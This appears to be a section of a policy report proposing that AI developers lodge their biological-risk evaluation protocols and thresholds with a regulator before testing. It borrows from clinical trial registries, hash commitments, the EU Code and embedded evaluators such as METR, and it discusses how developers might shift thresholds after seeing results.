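Several researchers have asked for parts of what lodging would involve. In 2024 METR published an example protocol for testing whether models can cause harm by acting autonomously. METR wanted a protocol that a developer could specify in advance, that relied as little as possible on the judgement of a few people, and that an outside evaluator could audit. It also wanted a small team to be able to run the protocol in about a month for a few million dollars.

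In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go further and want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. One such assumption is that a model that fails the test task would also fail at the real, dangerous one. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would have to stop if they found them inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI.

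Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds with a shared measurement procedure. Auditors could use these now to compare companies, and an oversight body could enforce them if governments created one. Anterola's group could not derive a defensible minimum for biology, so for now a regulator would have to accept each company's own biological thresholds.

Others have proposed a regime more like drug approval. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a safety review like the FDA's before companies deploy AI widely, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing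 AI risks* (2023) that licences would become hard to enforce as training got cheaper and would concentrate the industry in a few companies. The Trump administration wants a single federal law instead of separate state ones, an aim that Wiley sees as in tension with the RAISE Act.

Lodging is a much smaller step than licensing because the regulator would receive the plan but have no say over the release. A slow or timid official could not hold up a product. Lodging would still add paperwork and a government deadline in the weeks when developers are busiest, and a company that objects to any federal or state role would object to it too.

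### How lodging could work

The procedure below is an illustration. It combines the rules for registering trials with parts of the EU Code.

1. Before it runs any biology test that could affect a decision about a model, the developer asks the regulator for an entry. The regulator gives each model one number and never deletes an entry, even if the developer abandons the model.
2. The developer files the full protocol, including the thresholds and the rule for getting from scores to a decision.
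3. Within ten working days, the regulator checks that every field is complete and specific, and sends back any entry that is not. It does not approve the plan.
4. The regulator publishes a stub, a short version of the entry without the sensitive parts.
5. The developer notifies the regulator on the day testing starts. The public stub shows the date.
6. The developer files any later change as an amendment, with the old text, the new text, the reason and a list of who had seen which results.
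7. The developer files the results by the day of release, or six months after testing starts if that comes sooner, whatever they show. The form has a row for every planned test, so a skipped test appears as "not run".
8. The regulator compares the results with the protocol and publishes any differences. When the developer retires the tests, the regulator publishes the protocol without its hazardous details.

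The six-month limit is meant for models that are never released publicly. If results were due only on release, a developer whose model did alarmingly well could keep using it internally without filing the results.

A rule of "one entry per model" needs a definition of a model, because developers make many versions of each. The EU Code generally counts the versions as one model, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. Under that definition, a developer could not lodge a plan for a heavily filtered version and treat tests of the unfiltered one as separate.

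The table shows an invented entry, with the threshold from the invented uplift trial in the previous section.

| Field | Regulator's copy | Public stub |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Entry 2027-014, with the model's internal name | Entry 2027-014, with the developer's name |
| Tests | Every task, answer key and grading guide | One benchmark of virology questions; one uplift trial with novices |
| Rule-out mark for the trial | Upper limit of the uplift ratio below 2 | The same |
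| Dates | Lodged 3 March; testing began 24 March | The same |
| Amendments | Old and new text, reasons, who had seen what | Number, dates, and whether anyone had seen results |
| Results | All scores, due by 24 September | The verdict on each mark, due by the same day |

The threshold (e.g. "an upper limit below 2"), the dates, the number of people in the trial and the rule for combining several tests can all be public because they don't help an attacker. The tasks and answers are hazardous, but a reader doesn't need them to notice that the threshold has changed.

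The EU could get much of this by splitting the Model Report in two. Companies already have to describe their tests, scoring and methods of eliciting capabilities, so they could submit that part before testing and the results afterwards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) also provides a template for the framework, written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer and drawing mainly on the EU Code.

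### What can stay secret

Drug companies made a similar argument for secrecy between 2004 and 2006, when the World Health Organization was deciding which items every trial registry should contain. Some companies wanted to deposit five of the 20 items then on the list but delay making them public, because competitors might profit from them. The five were the trial's scientific title, the name of the treatment, the planned number of participants, the primary outcome and the key secondary outcomes.

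Without these items, readers could not have known what a trial was testing or noticed a switched outcome. In May 2006 the WHO called for all 20 items to be made public at registration.

This is only a partial precedent for AI-bio evaluations. The case for openness rested partly on patients, who accept risks in a trial so that others can learn from it, and a benchmark has no patients. Publishing a biology test can also be more dangerous than publishing a drug protocol, because a good test may show which steps a model can now help with. But the companies' argument in 2004 was about competition, and AI developers will make that argument too. Competition doesn't justify keeping the thresholds confidential, since the large developers already publish theirs in their frameworks.

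A better precedent for protecting commercial secrets is the US registry's delayed posting of entries for devices that are not yet on the market. An AI regulator could likewise withhold a model's name until its release. Under the device rule, however, the entry for a device that never reaches the market may stay hidden permanently. The six-month limit above is meant to prevent this in a lodging scheme.

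California's law has a useful rule for everything else. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. A stub might say "answer key withheld as hazardous", which would at least let a critic ask whether the reason is plausible.

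### Sealing a plan with a hash

A developer can also use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, to prove that it had a document on a given date without showing the document to anyone. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character code whatever the length of the file. The same file always gives the same code, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the code for "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its code or to make a second file with the same code.

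The developer finishes its protocol and publishes a hash of it somewhere with a reliable date. After the tests it releases the protocol, and anyone can recalculate the hash and compare. If the developer has raised a threshold from 60% to 65% in the meantime, the hashes will not match.

If a plan is short or predictable, a rival may be able to work out its contents from the hash. For example, a rival who guesses that the plan reads "a score below N% rules out concern" can hash the sentence for every N from 1 to 100 in well under a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the file before hashing it and reveals the number along with the plan.

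The hash cannot show that the developer sealed only one plan. Suppose the developer expects a new model to score between 40% and 80% on a benchmark. The developer writes eight protocols that differ only in the rule-out threshold, from 45% to 80% in steps of five, and publishes their hashes in different places. Outsiders cannot tell that the hashes are related. The model scores 63%. The developer opens the protocol with the 65% threshold, announces that the model scored below it, and never mentions the other seven. The hash matches and the date is genuine, but the developer has chosen its threshold after seeing the result.

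The one-number rule closes this gap, because a regulator that accepts only one protocol per model will notice a second. The hash is less important when the regulator already holds the protocol, but it is still useful. The regulator puts it on the public stub, and once the protocol is public, anyone can check that it is the version the developer lodged. This protects the public if the regulator and the company become too close, as congressional staff thought had happened with aducanumab.

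A hash also cannot show that testing had not begun when it was published. A developer could run the benchmark, write a protocol that suits the results, and then publish its hash. The notice that testing has started also depends on the developer's word, unless someone inside the company can confirm it.

### Who could hold the plans

A government body is the obvious recipient for the protocol and thresholds. The EU's AI Office has the legal powers, and a 60-member Scientific Panel of independent experts supports it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience of testing models for dangerous abilities, but it relies on developers' consent. In the United States, New York's new office will have the power to write rules and the federal testers have access to models,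 but neither has both.

Evaluators working inside the companies could do the part of the work officials can't. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

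OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. None of the four is mainly a biosecurity organisation.

An early METR report on Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of these arrangements. In November, METR published its estimate of how much Anthropic's progress in AI research had sped up, and said the company's August risk report had understated the speedup. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers learned that METR disagreed with the company but could not check most of its reasons.

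Embedded evaluators could confirm the day testing started and whether a team had run tests that it left out of its report. They are less suitable as the only holders of the plans, because the company chooses them, sets the terms and could presumably end the arrangement. A regulator could keep the protocol and the dates, with embedded evaluators as witnesses, and set its own limit on redactions. Under that limit, a company could black out hazardous tasks and trade secrets but not thresholds, dates or verdicts.

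The EU Code already requires outside evaluators for most new models. They must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. The Code exempts models that are no riskier than an earlier one and companies that searched early but found nobody qualified. A bill in the New York State Senate would provide for third parties to verify that large developers comply with their own frameworks. The developer would hire the verifier, which could not be its affiliate.

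### Objections and replies

AI evaluations have no equivalent of a clinical trial's unblinding, because developers test a model repeatedly during training and know how its predecessor scored. By the final evaluation, they may be able to predict the result to within a few points.

Open-label drug trials have a similar problem, and investigators deal with it by fixing the plan before the first patient enrols. AI developers can come close to this by dividing their tasks into two sets, as METR did in its 2024 protocol. Staff use the development set freely to find the best way to draw out the model's abilities, and they take the official score from the test set. If they have never run the test set on an earlier version of the model, the date they lodged the thresholds is still evidence that they chose them before seeing any test results. The EU Code has companies define "trigger points" for interim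 checks in advance, such as a stage of development or an amount of computing, and the entry could list these like interim analyses in a trial.

METR also has a rule for repeated runs. If the 95% confidence interval for a model's score includes the threshold, the evaluator either treats the model as above the threshold or reruns all the tasks until the interval lies below it, correcting for early stopping. Without the correction, a developer could keep rerunning the tests until the model passed by chance.

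Developers also object that fixed thresholds go out of date. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping prespecified evaluations in 2024. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the experts who drafted the EU chapter asked for it to be reviewed about every two years, with rare emergency updates. The objection is strong against a threshold meant to last for years, but weaker against one lodged for a single model, which has to last only until the tests are over. The next model gets a new entry, and the regulator can see how the thresholds differ.

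The hard case is a threshold that turns out to be wrong after a model has crossed it. METR thought the right response would often be to pause and build better tests. It also warned that developers would be under intense pressure to design the new tests to give the result they wanted, and it called for independent experts to scrutinise any update. A lodging scheme could require the stricter safeguards to stay in place until the developer has lodged the new plan and reported its results.

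Test results, like thresholds, go out of date, because people find better ways to use a model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from cybersecurity. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of software flaws of a common type. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. They conclude that evaluations can show what a model can do but cannot set an upper limit on its abilities.

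A company could therefore lodge a rule-out threshold, follow its plan perfectly and still be wrong. Lodging doesn't prevent this, but the protocol can set an expiry date for the result. The EU Code has companies update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A protocol could also name events that would require a retest, such as a new technique that raises scores on similar tests by a set amount.

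Some lodged plans would probably go unread. The FDA and medical journals have often failed to check what sponsors registered. The risk is greater with sealed protocols, because outsiders like the COMPare team cannot check them against published results. But the workload is far smaller. The FDA has thousands of overdue trials to chase, whereas a few large developers probably release dozens of models a year between them. A public list of entries would also let anyone see that results were overdue, as the Oxford tracker does for trials. A protocol that nobody reads this year can still be consulted after a later dispute or accident, and the developer can't be sure it will stay unread.

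A regulator might also lack the expertise to judge a biology protocol. The AI Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, is a computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI systems. But the regulator needs care more than specialist knowledge to check that an entry is complete, that it came in before testing and that the results match it. Judging whether a threshold is sensible does require specialists, so the regulator could call on outside biologists. Until it has them, it should state on every stub that accepting an entry is not approval, or companies may advertise a lodged plan as an approved one.
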